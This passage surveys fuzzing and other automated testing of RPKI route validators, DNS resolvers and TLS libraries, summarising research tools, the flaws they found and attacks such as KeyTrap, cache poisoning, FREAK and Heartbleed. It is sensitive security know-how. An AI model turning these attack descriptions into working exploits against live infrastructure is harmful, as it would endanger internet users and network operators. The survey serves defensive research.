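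Repairing the links can also undo damage the fuzzer made on purpose. If the fuzzer corrupts a signature to test the validator, a repair step that signs the record properly removes the corruption. But if the repair step leaves signatures alone, tests of anything else fail at the first check. A general-purpose fuzzer has no way to distinguish deliberate damage from damage that needs repair.

This process is also slow. When Schulmann and Vogel gave Routinator a single test record inside a valid repository, the program spent about 13% of its time on that record and the remainder on the rest of the repository. Even after they stored the parts that never change, a standard fuzzer tested only about ten records a second.

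### CURE and its 18 flaws

CURE, the first fuzzer built for validators, builds a complete, correctly signed repository around each test record, lets the validators fetch everything in the normal way, and examines their output. Testing one ordinary record takes eight supporting records and five signatures. Mirdita and colleagues used CURE to test validators with randomly damaged records, which mostly exercise the code that reads records, and with well-formed records that have odd contents, which reach the code that decides whether to trust them. APNIC's *Crashing the party vulnerabilities in RPKI RP software* (2024) describes the tool in plainer terms.

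CURE tested Routinator, rpki-client, Fort and OctoRPKI, a validator that is no longer maintained. It checked for crashes and for disagreements between the programs about which records to accept. It ran for eight hours on each of nine record types, about 648 million tests in all, and found no new flaws after the fourth hour on any type.

Together with a manual reading of the code, this uncovered 18 flaws, 17 of which crashed a validator. Schulmann and Vogel, who both worked on CURE, later attributed 89% of the flaws it found to parsing code. *Pruning the Tree* (2025) likewise traced 29 of the 47 validator vulnerabilities it counted over five years to decoding and processing records.

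The remaining flaw was a path traversal in Routinator, which let a malicious repository write files outside their intended folder. In versions before 0.12.0, an attacker could use it to add a false root of trust, after which Routinator would accept forged records. Mirdita and colleagues estimated from version numbers that this stronger attack affected 79.4% of Routinator installations. The true share was probably much lower, because the flaw also required an option that operators had to turn on, and the researchers could not see that setting from outside.

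Writing a validator in a memory-safe language did not ensure better results. Routinator is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, yet the team counted 11 bugs in it. Many came from assertions, which are checks that stop the program when something happens that its developers had ruled out. Stopping is safer than corrupting memory, but it still takes the validator down. CURE found no vulnerabilities in rpki-client, which is written in C, without Rust's memory protections, and uses the TLS library OpenSSL for much of its parsing.

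The fuzzer did not find all the flaws in the total. Mirdita and colleagues thank two students in a university seminar for discovering the one crash in Fort, which is in the part that communicates with routers, not the part that reads records.

CURE also found that the validators disagreed on real data. In June 2023, the team ran them on the global records at the same moment, and Routinator accepted 441,770 entries while Fort accepted 435,002. Most of the gap came from 6,405 address blocks, the majority of them Amazon's, that Fort rejected over a naming issue. Networks that relied on Fort left those blocks open to hijacking, and Amazon had no easy way to notice. This happened without an attack or a crash. The team blamed a vague standard, and Jacobsen and colleagues later found the same cause behind 23 of 61 such disagreements.

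Two years after CURE, *Fuzzing RPKI Validators with Semantic and Structural Awareness* (Shang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presented RFuzz, a fuzzer that generates records from a formal grammar. Schulmann and Vogel report that it found seven disagreements between validators. They attribute the small number to RFuzz's limited set of alterations and its lack of feedback from the code.

### CAT, and what feedback added

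CURE also had no coverage guidance. CAT, the tool in *Batch Me If You Can*, adds it and tests records in large batches to make it fast enough.

Batching puts a thousand test records into one repository, so the validator has to check everything around them only once. But the fuzzer can then measure only which code the batch as a whole reached. Schulmann and Vogel give the example of a batch of 10,000 records in which one record reaches 100 new branches of code. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer would count the whole batch as a success and go on altering the 9,999 useless records along with the useful one.

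CAT solves this by reading the coverage counters repeatedly while the validator runs. Some of those counters rise by exactly one for each record, so if one is at 42 when new code first runs, the forty-second record triggered it. In tests with batches of 1,000, this method identified the right record about 99% of the time in Routinator and every time in Fort and rpki-client.

CAT also starts from better initial records, half of them taken from the real RPKI and half generated. It tracks which parts it has deliberately damaged and repairs everything else, which resolves the dilemma about signatures.

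The experiment covered Routinator, rpki-client, Fort, OctoRPKI and Prover. CAT measured coverage in the first three, whose compilers support it, and ran the other two on the same records. The fuzzer ran on each type of record four times, for two hours each, starting afresh each time. It tested 300 million records within seven days on one eight-core desktop-class computer.

CAT checked for faults in four ways. It looked for crashes and for batches that took more than twice the normal time. It also put a correct record from a separate, imaginary address holder in every test repository, and raised an alarm if that record was missing from a validator's output, since one holder's bad data should never affect another's. Finally, it compared the validators' results with each other.

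Schulmann and Vogel found 21 new flaws. Vendors have assigned CVEs to eight, with severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. Fifteen showed up as crashes. Of the other six, the control record exposed four, the time limit one and the comparison one.

All four flaws found with the control record were in Prover, which responded to certain faulty records by discarding everything published under the same regional registry. This removes protection from other address holders under that registry. Prover kept running and serving data to routers, so a test that looks only for crashes would have missed these flaws. An operator might well miss them too, because a validator that has lost some of its records still appears to work normally.

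The time limit caught one flaw, which let a repository stall rpki-client's fetching of data. CAT found a crash in the same program. CURE had found no flaws in rpki-client, so the program's good result in 2023 was partly due to the weakness of the test. That weakness also explains why CURE's fuzzer had found all it could by halfway through each run.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

In the same experiment, Schulmann and Vogel tested libFuzzer, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer. They adapted Routinator so that libFuzzer could build well-formed records for it, then ran the fuzzer for three sessions of eight hours and found no flaws. They describe this set-up only for Routinator, where CAT found two of its 21 flaws, so the result has little bearing on the other 19.

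Comparisons between versions of CAT are more informative because they change one thing at a time. Without feedback for each record, CAT found 15 of the 21 flaws and missed the other six even when it ran for 24 hours. These 15 are not the same as the 15 crashes, since at least one crash in Fort needed the feedback. Triggering each of the six missed flaws required a particular combination of values. With feedback, the fuzzer could find those values one at a time, as in the three-byte example.

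Feedback on whole batches improved coverage by only about 2% over no feedback, compared with about 27% for feedback on each record. But when the team removed CAT's parts one at a time, removing the step that repairs signatures and links caused the greatest loss. The collection of real records also mattered more than feedback in the long run. Most of CAT's success therefore seems to come from producing records that validators don't reject outright, with feedback then helping to find the last and best-hidden flaws.

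When CURE was run again for the comparison, it found none of the 21 and 47% fewer new code paths. The researchers had an interest in their new tool doing better, but CURE was also partly their own work.

CAT found every flaw quickly. The slowest to find took at most about 800 rounds of 1,000 records each, or about 18 minutes at the speed of the slowest validator, roughly 730 records a second. Validators had been running in production for years with these flaws because building the tool was the hard part.

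### Severity scores and real danger

The flaw with the score of 9.8 is a buffer overflow in Fort, which let the program write more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Schulmann and Vogel used it to run their own code on the machine, but only with the ordinary protections of modern compilers and operating systems switched off. With the protections on, Fort only crashed.

Fort's developers kept the critical score, and their reasons seem fair. Validators usually sit in the part of a network where engineers manage the routers, so an intruder there would be well placed to go further into the network. An old compiler may also leave the protections out, and a second flaw might defeat them. Still, Fort made up only 3 to 5% of validator installations, and the score of 9.8 overstates what an attacker could do to a typical one.

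Fort had eight of the 21 flaws and Prover had four. Routinator and rpki-client, which together make up more than 90% of installations, had two each. The two plain crashes in Routinator probably put more networks at risk than the overflow did.

The validators Fort and rpki-client both rely on OpenSSL to parse records. CAT found no flaws in OpenSSL's own code, but it found eight in how the validators handled OpenSSL's output, such as assuming that a result could never be empty.

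All the tests ran on isolated machines, and there is little evidence that anyone has exploited such flaws. According to innovations-report's *Severe Vulnerabilities Discovered in Software to Protect Internet Routing*, a reprint of the press release on CURE, nobody knew whether hackers had already exploited the flaws it found. Schulmann and Vogel report no attacks. The closest sign of hostile activity was a request bearing the name of an open-source fuzzer, logged by the repository that Mirdita and colleagues ran in 2025. They interpreted it as a first attempt to crash a live repository, which is the publishing side of the system, rather than a validator.

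An attacker would first have to register address space and then publish the malicious record under it, which leaves a trail. That may deter some people, but it apparently did not deter the owner of the spam addresses that Dirksen came across.

The developers have patched all the flaws CAT found except those in OctoRPKI, which has no maintainer. But in July 2025, 43% of the validators that Mirdita and colleagues observed had publicly known vulnerabilities, up from 31.8% in 2022. New networks tended to start with the latest version, while established networks kept running old versions. OctoRPKI still made up 1.65% of installations, and some discontinued validators were running inside internet providers' own networks.

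The security firm X41 D-Sec audited Routinator in early 2026 and found more flaws. NLnet Labs, which develops Routinator, announced the fixes that June in *Routinator 0.15.2 ‘Irgendwas ist immer’ released* (2026) and assigned four CVEs. Most of the flaws were crashes on certain input data, and one was a possible path traversal that would let an attacker alter the stored records.

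## What has automated testing found in DNS servers?

A DNS resolver is easier for a stranger to reach than a route validator, because the stranger doesn't need to hold any internet addresses. They only need to own a cheap domain and get somebody to look it up. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions images in emails and advertisements, which make the recipient's software ask its resolver for an address. A company's resolver can therefore process a stranger's records even if only staff can use it.

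In *RESOLVERFUZZ*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses for five days in 2022 and found 1,815,017 open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone. They identified the software on 848,708 of them. BIND ran on 5.7% of these, Unbound and PowerDNS on 1.4% each, and Knot on 43 machines. The rest ran Microsoft's DNS server, Dnsmasq (a small program common on home routers), public DNS services or something else.

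The scan could not reach resolvers that internet providers reserve for their own customers, so it probably understates the use of BIND and Unbound. BIND can also act as a name server, and the security company Black Duck puts its share of name servers at nearly two thirds.

### A quarter-century of published flaws

Before building a fuzzer, Zhang, Bai and colleagues collected 423 CVEs from 1999 to 2023 for DNS software. They focused on the 291 in six open-source programs: BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver, PowerDNS Recursor, MaraDNS and Technitium. Of these, 245 affected resolvers and 46 affected only name servers.

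Of the 245 resolver flaws, 109 caused no crash, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed them. Of these, 46 let an attacker plant false records in the resolver's cache, its store of answers (an attack called cache poisoning). Another 39 let an attacker waste the resolver's resources, and 24 had other effects, such as serving users whom the operator meant to exclude.

Even among the 136 crashes, only 43 involved corrupted memory. Most of the others came from failed assertions, which a memory-safe language does not prevent, as Routinator's crashes showed.

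Two other findings influenced the design of the fuzzer. A single message could trigger 222 of the 245 flaws (91%), so a search could find most of the known flaws without trying long exchanges of messages. Only 13 flaws affected all the programs, which suggests that independent developers seldom make the same mistake and that comparing programs should expose many of their mistakes.

Both findings are based on flaws that people had already discovered. The researchers acknowledge that flaws with short triggers may dominate the list because they are easier to find. Mistakes shared by several programs may also be rare on the list because comparing the programs doesn't reveal them. BIND accounts for 144 of the 245 flaws, but it is also the most widely used and most tested of the six programs.

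### How ResolverFuzz works

ResolverFuzz generates each query together with a matching response. One script acts as the user and sends the query to the resolver, and another acts as the domain's name server and returns the response. Because the two match, the resolver accepts many responses that it would otherwise discard without processing. ResolverFuzz builds the messages from a grammar of the DNS format, weighted toward the parts where flaws have been found before, and also alters some bytes at random in about one in ten messages.

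The root servers and everything below them are imitations running on the same computer, so tests do not wait for the real internet or risk damaging it. The tool resets each resolver after each test so that one test cannot affect the next. It runs only about three tests a second, but each test is a whole exchange with several programs.

The tool detects crashes by checking whether the resolver is still running. To detect wasted resources, it records how many queries the resolver sends, how large the responses are, how long an answer takes and how often the resolver searches its own cache. It flags a test if any of these measures is higher than in 90% of that resolver's other tests.

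Cache poisoning is harder to detect because no program can serve as the model of correct behaviour. ResolverFuzz instead runs the same exchange with several resolvers and flags any difference in the records they store. Of 718,609 tests, 257,390 produced differences, but most were false alarms with legitimate causes. Software sorted the differences into 22 groups by size and pattern. The researchers then split the groups further with their own rules and examined samples by hand.

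ResolverFuzz reports finding no good measure of progress towards semantic bugs, so it does not track which code a test reaches. Tracking code coverage later helped CAT find flaws in route validators, though mostly crashes.

### The 23 flaws

In just under 66 hours of testing, ResolverFuzz found 23 flaws in the six programs, all within the first five hours. Developers confirmed or fixed 19 of them, and 15 received CVEs.

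| Effect | Published resolver flaws, 1999–2023 | Flaws found by ResolverFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| False or unwanted records in the cache | 46 | 13 |
| Excessive use of resources | 39 | 9 |
| Other, without a crash | 24 | 0 |
| Crash | 136 | 1 |
| Total | 245 | 23 |

The 23 flaws are of 12 distinct types, with each flaw counted once for every program that has it. Unbound had six; BIND, Knot and PowerDNS had four each; Technitium had three; and MaraDNS had two.

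The most serious flaw affected BIND, Knot and Technitium. If an operator set one of these programs to forward some queries to another server and look up the rest itself, the program could store records that the answering server had no authority to give. An attacker could have redirected every name under an ending such as .com for all of that resolver's users. The developers of all three programs patched the flaw.

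Only 19 of the 718,609 tests revealed this flaw, and the sorting software split them across five groups, one of which held more than 39,000 other tests. People still had to recognise the flaw in the results. It also depended on a configuration that a fuzzer using default settings would never have tried, as did the memory error that survived in FRRouting for four years.

All six programs had another flaw. When a registry cancelled a domain, for example because criminals were using it, the owner could keep parts of it working for a resolver's users long afterwards. Comparing the programs revealed the flaw even though they all shared it, because they accepted slightly different responses and their caches differed.

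One resource flaw could make PowerDNS search its cache 384 times for a query that needed only one search in other programs. Another could make Knot send 100 follow-up queries when a limit of five, introduced to stop an earlier attack, should have applied. Neither flaw would bring down a large resolver alone, but attackers look for flaws that make the victim do much more work than they do.

The single crash was in BIND, whose developers had already fixed it in a later version after their own test. For comparison, Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran three existing fuzzers against BIND, two of them for ten hours in each of four configurations and one for seven days. None crashed it. BIND rejected most of their messages early because they didn't match any exchange in progress.

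This comparison is less informative than it looks because the three fuzzers could detect only crashes, not the other 22 flaws, and ResolverFuzz itself found only one crash. The result mainly indicates that crashes in BIND had become rare after years of fuzzing by its developers and others. Black Duck, for example, describes a denial-of-service flaw that its researchers caught in development versions of BIND before it reached a stable release. The company sells security testing and uses the case to advertise fuzzing, but an early catch like this would also explain why later fuzzers found so little.

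ResolverFuzz could have missed several kinds of flaw. The researchers could not read the caches of Knot and MaraDNS, so on those two programs they only replayed tests that had already exposed a flaw elsewhere, and would have missed any caching mistake unique to either one. A trial with sequences of five exchanges found nothing new, but the exchanges in each sequence were unrelated, so the trial is weak evidence about flaws that depend on a series of related exchanges. The researchers also switched DNSSEC off because it produced many harmless disagreements between resolvers, which left the most complicated part of a modern resolver untested.

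### Other fuzzers, and tests from the standard

Bushart and Rossow (2023) also compared resolvers in *ResolFuzz*. They tested seven and replaced some of the manual sorting with rules that separate harmless differences from possible threats. They found wrong answers and a possible way to amplify traffic in PowerDNS. In two less common programs, systemd's resolved and trust-dns, they found that an attacker could start a denial of service that then kept itself going. The two teams, working at about the same time, found different flaws with similar methods, partly because they tested different programs. This is some reason to think that neither found everything that comparison can find.

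BGF-DR, a later fuzzer for resolvers, adds the feedback that ResolverFuzz lacked by tracking the code each test reaches and the internal states the resolver passes through. It still relies on comparison and hand-written rules to decide which results matter.

Closed-source servers have had less automated testing, although 90 of the 423 CVEs concerned Microsoft's DNS software. *SemFuzz* (2026) reports a cache-poisoning flaw in the Windows DNS server, which checked that a response contained the requested record and then stored everything in the response. SemFuzz checks a server's behaviour against what the tester expects for each message, so it needs no second program for comparison. Its mistakes come from wrong expectations. In one case, the test generator altered a name incorrectly, and the tool reported a correct answer as a fault.

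Testers can also use the DNS standards to work out how a server should behave. This suits name servers because the same records and question should nearly always produce the same answer. SCALE, a method that Kakarla and colleagues published in 2022, generates small sets of domain records and matching questions. It does this through symbolic execution, which MESSI later applied to BGP. Differences between name servers' answers then show where one of them has departed from the standard. SCALE does not test caching or the lookups that a resolver makes on a user's behalf.

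For resolvers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues saw no specification precise enough to use in this way. *Declarative DNS* (2026) partly meets this need with a formal model of how a resolver should behave. The evaluation used tests from Ferret, the generator built for SCALE, to compare the model with BIND and Knot on 140,572 queries, including the results of DNSSEC validation, and found general agreement. Most of the disagreements arose because real resolvers limit how many aliases they will follow, and a few exposed a loop in Knot during one kind of DNSSEC lookup. The comparison was meant to check the model, so general agreement is stronger evidence that the model is accurate than that BIND and Knot have no flaws.

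*Dart* (2026) describes ten tests written by hand from the standards and run on four open-source resolvers and one commercial one. The tests found significant departures from the standards. For instance, BIND, Knot and Unbound all processed a type of query that, on the researchers' reading of the standard, they should have refused. Comparing only those three with one another would not have revealed this, because they all behaved the same way. Not every departure is a security flaw, and developers sometimes depart from a standard on purpose.

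### KeyTrap

Heftrig and colleagues found KeyTrap, the best-known DNSSEC flaw, by studying the DNSSEC standards rather than by fuzzing. They then confirmed it by reading resolver code and running tests.

The flaw comes from rules meant to keep domains reachable. Domain owners replace their signing keys from time to time, and during the change old and new keys and signatures exist side by side. A resolver that gave up at the first failed check would cut its users off from healthy domains. The standard therefore requires a resolver to try every key that might fit a signature, and a later document recommends trying every signature too. Following both rules can mean checking every possible key against every signature. If ten keys might fit each of ten signatures, the resolver may have to make 100 checks before rejecting the record, or 400 if both numbers double. An attacker who owns a signed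 domain can make the numbers much larger.

In tests on one processor core, a single response stopped PowerDNS from answering for about three minutes, Unbound for about 17 minutes and BIND for more than 16 hours. All the validating resolvers the team tested were vulnerable, and Google, Cloudflare, Quad9 and OpenDNS confirmed that their public services were too. In December 2023, about 31% of web users worldwide relied on resolvers that validate DNSSEC.

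The flaw came from the standard, but how long each program stalled depended on its code. BIND chose the next key to try in a very inefficient way, which hardly matters with two keys but matters a great deal with hundreds. Unbound asked the name server again after each failure and repeated the whole job five more times. Knot stalled for only 51 seconds, because a memory limit that its developers regarded as a bug discarded most of the keys. The longest stalls apply only to a resolver with a single worker. With two workers, Unbound still answered about half its queries, and an attacker would have needed a few more requests to stop it completely.

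The rule about keys dates from 1999, and BIND had followed it since 2000 and Unbound since 2007. A speaker at a 2019 meeting of network operators had raised the underlying weakness, and a student had tried to build an attack from it. Neither produced a convincing demonstration, and vendors did nothing. Heftrig and colleagues compare this to the predictable port numbers that made DNS easier to forge, which experts also worried about for years and vendors fixed only after Dan Kaminsky demonstrated an attack in 2008.

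Fixing KeyTrap took several attempts. The researchers told a closed group of 31 vendors, operators and standards experts about the flaw in November 2023. Developers wanted small changes that they could test quickly, but the researchers kept finding ways around them. One early patch for Knot did not work as intended, and a patched version of BIND crashed after about 70 seconds of testing. Akamai produced the first patch to withstand every variant of the attack, which limited several kinds of work at once. Most resolver vendors planned to release patches by early February 2024.

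All of these patches violate the standard to some extent because they skip work it requires. They also only reduce the problem. Under full load, one malicious request to a patched Unbound still used as much processing as eight ordinary ones. Heftrig and colleagues conclude that a complete fix would require revising DNSSEC itself.

### Would a fuzzer have caught it?

A fuzzer that timed its targets would almost certainly have detected a resolver that stopped for 51 seconds, let alone 16 hours. ResolverFuzz did measure time, but it ran with DNSSEC switched off, so none of its tests could have triggered the slow DNSSEC checks.

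Even with DNSSEC on, ResolverFuzz might easily have missed a resolver that was stuck for hours. The tool reset every resolver that stayed silent for five seconds, and 20.7% of a sample of 20,000 tests ended without any reply, so a stuck resolver would have looked much like one waiting for a message that never came. Comparing the resolvers' answers would not have helped, because they all failed in the same way.

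The larger obstacle was that a test would have needed a correctly signed domain with an unusual number of keys that could fit the same signature. Hardly any real domain has even two. Heftrig and colleagues found only two that did in a list of the million most popular domains, so a fuzzer that started from recorded traffic would have had almost no examples to build on. Random changes would have been unlikely to produce such a domain either.

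A timing oracle could have recognised KeyTrap, but no fuzzer of the time was likely to generate the input that triggers it. CAT's time limit later caught a flaw in a route validator, so this kind of oracle can work on signed data once the records get past the signature checks. Schulmann and Vogel, who worked on CURE, also helped discover KeyTrap, but they found it by reading.

### DNSSEC since KeyTrap

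Later searches of DNSSEC have mostly used methods other than fuzzing. *LAPRAD* (2025) describes a search, assisted by a language model, that led to three new ways to flush a resolver's cache. All three use signed responses about 144 times the average size to push out the answers the resolver has stored, so it has to look those names up again. BIND, Unbound and Knot all accepted and stored the responses in a test environment. These attacks consume memory instead of processing time, so patches that limit signature checks would not necessarily stop them.

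The most striking result came from formal analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol in logic and have a program look for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang, Bertino and colleagues (2025) built models from ten DNSSEC standards and checked 23 properties, of which six failed. Three of the failures were known attacks, which was a useful check on the models, and three were new.

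The worst of the new flaws lets the owner of one signed domain plant false records for other names under the same ending. A vulnerable resolver then passes these records to its users marked as authenticated, which DNSSEC is meant to prevent. One standard explains how to check a signed record that stands for many names, and another lets resolvers reuse such a record to answer later questions. Neither requires a check that the names covered belong to the domain that signed the record. The tested versions of BIND, Unbound, Knot and PowerDNS all lacked this check, though Unbound blocked the basic form of the attack by validating its answers a second time before sending them. All four vendors have released fixes.

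The flaw had a narrower reach than KeyTrap. It works only under domain endings that use a particular method of proving that a name does not exist, and in September 2026 the researchers found that 52 of 1,438 endings used it. It also needs a resolver that reuses records in the way described, and 3,742 of the 62,618 open validating resolvers scanned in May 2026 (6.0%) showed signs of doing so. The demonstrated attack also cannot simply overwrite the records of an existing domain.

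The proof program found the violation in under a second, but most of the discovery happened before that. The researchers picked out 406 passages from 41 standards that mention the relevant parts of a resolver, and identified by hand 52 points where one document depends on another. The model that exposed the flaw is small and uses names they chose, and they did not keep the original logs, so an outsider cannot easily tell how far the program led them to the flaw and how far it confirmed something they already suspected.

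Qifan Zhang and Zhou Li worked on both this analysis and ResolverFuzz, and Zhang, Bertino and colleagues describe the two as complementary. The analysis can find a gap in the standard that every program shares, but it does not examine any program's code. It also leaves out how much work a resolver has to do, so it would not have found KeyTrap.

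## What has automated testing found in TLS software?

A TLS library does three jobs that automated tests can check separately. Its parsers turn incoming bytes into messages, its handshake code determines which message may come next and which keys to use, and its certificate code checks whether the other side has proved its identity.

Anyone who can connect to a server can reach its parsers and handshake code. Reaching a browser is harder, because the attacker has to draw it to a server they run or get between it and a real server, for instance by hijacking a route or forging a DNS answer. Browsers do most certificate checking, so an attacker usually needs one of those positions to exploit a mistake in it. A server checks certificates only if it asks its users for them, as some banks and company networks do.

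A parser flaw may crash the program or leak its memory, while a mistake in the handshake or certificate code more often lets an attacker impersonate someone without disrupting the program.

### Comparing certificate checkers

Developers used to test certificate checks with small sets of certificates. NSS, the library in Firefox, came with 54 test certificates, OpenSSL with 44 and MatrixSSL with nine, according to the slides for *Using Frankencerts*. Most were well-formed, so they revealed little about how a library treats a bad certificate.

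*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) described the first large-scale test of certificate validation code. The researchers collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, cut them into parts, and randomly recombined these with some artificial parts to make 8,127,600 "frankencerts". Each was well formed, so a library would read it, but many contained combinations that no real authority had issued.

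The team tested eight libraries on every frankencert and looked for disagreements between them. They had planned to include a ninth, cryptlib, but it did not check the chain of certificates at all. According to a comment in its source code, most users outside web browsing "don't go for the commercial CA racket". The team also tested six browsers.

A script grouped the disagreements by the exact combination of results. If one library accepted a certificate, another rejected it with error 34 and a third rejected it with error 1, the certificate went into a group labelled 0-34-1. The run produced 208 groups, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes by reading the libraries' code.

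Some of these flaws were serious. MatrixSSL and GnuTLS treated the holders of certain certificates in an obsolete format as certificate authorities, so an ordinary website owner with such a certificate could have issued certificates for any domain. GnuTLS's developers had meant to prevent this, but two settings in the code did not match. GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL ignored limits on which domains a lower-level authority may certify. Four libraries ignored the purpose stated in a certificate, so someone who stole a company's software-signing key could have impersonated its servers.

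Real certificates would have revealed few of these problems. Of the 16 that Brubaker and colleagues list, certificates in the original collection triggered four.

The majority was sometimes wrong. In one case, six of the eight libraries rejected a certificate chain that the standard explicitly allows. MatrixSSL accepted it only because it ignored the relevant rule, and only GnuTLS implemented the rule correctly.

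The comparison also found that when a certificate had both expired and come from an untrusted source, NSS, Safari and Chrome on Linux reported only that it had expired. Users tend to click through that warning because it usually means an administrator forgot to renew the certificate. In 2018, *DRLGENCERT*, which used deep learning to generate certificates, found that libraries still gave different reasons for rejecting the same certificate, and that each library gave only one reason.

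Testing with frankencerts missed a flaw in GnuTLS, discovered at about the same time, that made the library treat some parsing errors as successful checks. Only malformed certificates triggered the flaw, and every frankencert was well formed.

A year later, Chen and Su argued in *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* that blind recombination wasted most of its effort. Their tool, mucert, starts with a small set of real certificates and changes one at a time, using 37 kinds of alteration. It measures how many lines of a library's checking code the whole set reaches, and keeps any change that doesn't lower this number. If a change lowers the number from c to c′, mucert keeps it with probability e^(−b(c − c′)), where b is a small constant. With b at 0.033, mucert keeps a change that lowers the number from 7,200 to 7,180 about 52% of the time, and one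 that lowers it to 7,170 about 37% of the time. Accepting some losses stops the search from settling on the first good set it finds.

Chen and Su compared six libraries and three browsers. A thousand of their certificates caused three times as many distinct disagreements as the 8 million frankencerts. They reported more than 20 issues to developers, along with 357 further certificates that caused disagreements. Developers confirmed some of the issues, and the reports led to proposals to change the standards. Unclear standards were part of the problem, as they were when RPKI validators disagreed about Amazon's records.

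The two teams' totals are hard to compare because Brubaker and colleagues reduced their 208 disagreements to 15 causes, while Chen and Su counted only nine distinct ones among the same 208. The threefold gain depends on Chen and Su's way of counting. The finding that mucert needed thousands of times fewer certificates seems much more reliable.

TLS software that checks certificates perfectly will still accept a forged one from a certificate authority that an attacker has broken into, so testing the software will not detect such a forgery.

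### Messages in the wrong order

TLS offers several ways to set up a connection, each with its own sequence of messages. The standard lists the sequences, but each developer has to write one program that handles them all. If one method uses message A and then B, and another uses C and then D, a programmer who reuses code might accept "A or C, then B or D". That program handles both methods correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, which belongs to neither.

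Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues tested libraries for such mistakes in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017), first presented in 2015. Each test was a valid start to a connection followed by one message that should not come next. A correct library accepts the valid start and rejects the last message. The team generated tests by leaving out a required message, switching partway from one method to another, or repeating a message. They also tried random sequences, but it took too long to work out what each failure meant.

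Every message after the first few depends on keys and values from earlier ones, so a tester cannot just replay recorded messages in a new order. The researchers built their tool on miTLS, a TLS library they had already proved correct, and the tool filled in sensible values for whatever was missing.

| Library | Client: tests that exposed a fault | Server: tests that exposed a fault |
|---|---|---|
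| OpenSSL | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | not tested |
| NSS | 9 of 83 | not tested |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight libraries, including miTLS, and found serious flaws in six. They built ten practical attacks, eight of which let an attacker impersonate someone. GnuTLS, which had done badly on certificates, did best in these tests.

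The worst flaws affected Java and CyaSSL clients, which accepted a connection even if the server skipped the step that proves it holds the certificate's private key. An attacker on the network could pose as a bank by presenting the bank's genuine certificate, which anyone can download and which would pass the certificate check. Mono and CyaSSL servers let an attacker log in as any user whose public certificate the attacker had.

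OpenSSL's client failed only three tests, but one of its faults led to the FREAK attack. In the 1990s, US export rules had required some software to use deliberately weak keys, and libraries still contained the code for them. OpenSSL, SecureTransport and Mono could be made to accept such a key without requesting one. An attacker could break the key within hours and then impersonate the website. More than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported the weak keys, and most mobile and desktop browsers were vulnerable.

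A program flagged the fault behind FREAK. A team of researchers then read the flagged code, worked out what an attacker could do with it, and wrote the attack by hand. Other researchers helped them scan the internet and break real keys. All the faults the team could exploit now have fixes, but some that looked harmless stayed in place.

At about the same time, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll observed a library's replies and used machine learning to reconstruct the order of messages it accepts. They found faults in three libraries. Their method needs no source code, and *Identification of Bugs and Vulnerabilities in TLS Implementation for Windows Operating System* (2019) applied it to SChannel, Microsoft's closed-source library.

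Beurdouche and colleagues then wrote a replacement of about 500 lines for the part of OpenSSL that controls the order of messages, and proved that it follows their reading of the standard. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote that part from scratch for version 1.1.0, partly because of this work.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's developers announced in April 2014, was an out-of-bounds read (also called a buffer over-read), the same type of parser flaw that Forescout later found in FRRouting. The code for a minor keep-alive feature sent the extra memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, to whoever had made the request. That memory could hold passwords or the server's private key, and a request left no trace in ordinary logs.

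Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, independently found the Heartbleed flaw within a short time of each other. Mehta was reading OpenSSL's code line by line. The Codenomicon engineers were adding a feature to their commercial fuzzing tool so that it would look for leaks and failed security checks as well as crashes. The flaw had been in OpenSSL's releases for a little over two years, since March 2012.

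Attackers used Heartbleed within days of its announcement. The Canada Revenue Agency reported the theft of about 900 people's social insurance numbers, and police arrested a student. The security company TrustedSec later linked Heartbleed to the theft of 4.5 million patients' records from Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain. It is less clear whether anyone used the flaw before April 2014. Academics who searched stored network traffic found no sign of large-scale attacks before the announcement, but such recordings cover few networks and could easily miss a careful attacker.

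Heartbleed was not hard for a fuzzer to reach. Ammann, Hirschi and Kremer (2023), in *DY Fuzzing*, class it among the flaws that ordinary fuzzers of network messages are suited to finding. But reading a little too far seldom crashes a program, because the neighbouring memory usually belongs to the same program. OpenSSL also managed some of its memory itself, which hid such errors from tools that might have noticed them. A fuzzer that only detected crashes could therefore have triggered Heartbleed many times and discarded the input each time.

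In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck tested an old version of OpenSSL that contained the Heartbleed flaw, using AFL and AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. The two tools found the flaw in about six hours. Böck knew it was there, which makes a test much easier to set up, but the tools were general-purpose and AddressSanitizer had existed for about as long as the flaw.

### Searching over an attacker's moves

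Later, large fuzzing services tested OpenSSL and other TLS libraries continuously, and flaws as easy to reach as Heartbleed became rarer. Deeper parts of the handshake remained hard to test. In TLS 1.3, both sides encrypt nearly everything after the first messages, so a fuzzer that flips bits almost never produces a message that decrypts.

Ammann and colleagues tackled this with a model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. A Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network, so they can intercept, drop, repeat and invent messages. They can also encrypt or sign with any key they hold, but they cannot break the cryptography. The model treats a message as an expression instead of a string of bits. For example, senc(m, k) is message m encrypted with key k, and decrypting it with the same key returns m, which is written sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m.

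The fuzzer tlspuffin searches over sequences of protocol actions. It starts with normal connections, then skips or repeats a step, or replaces part of an expression with another. It computes the actual bytes only when it runs the test. In a few changes, it can produce a test that decrypts a message and re-encrypts it with a different key. A bit-flipping fuzzer would be about as unlikely to do this as to break the encryption by chance.

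The tool detects flaws in two ways. AddressSanitizer catches memory errors, and a set of rules can detect an authentication bypass by checking, for example, that client and server agree about who they are talking to when a connection completes.

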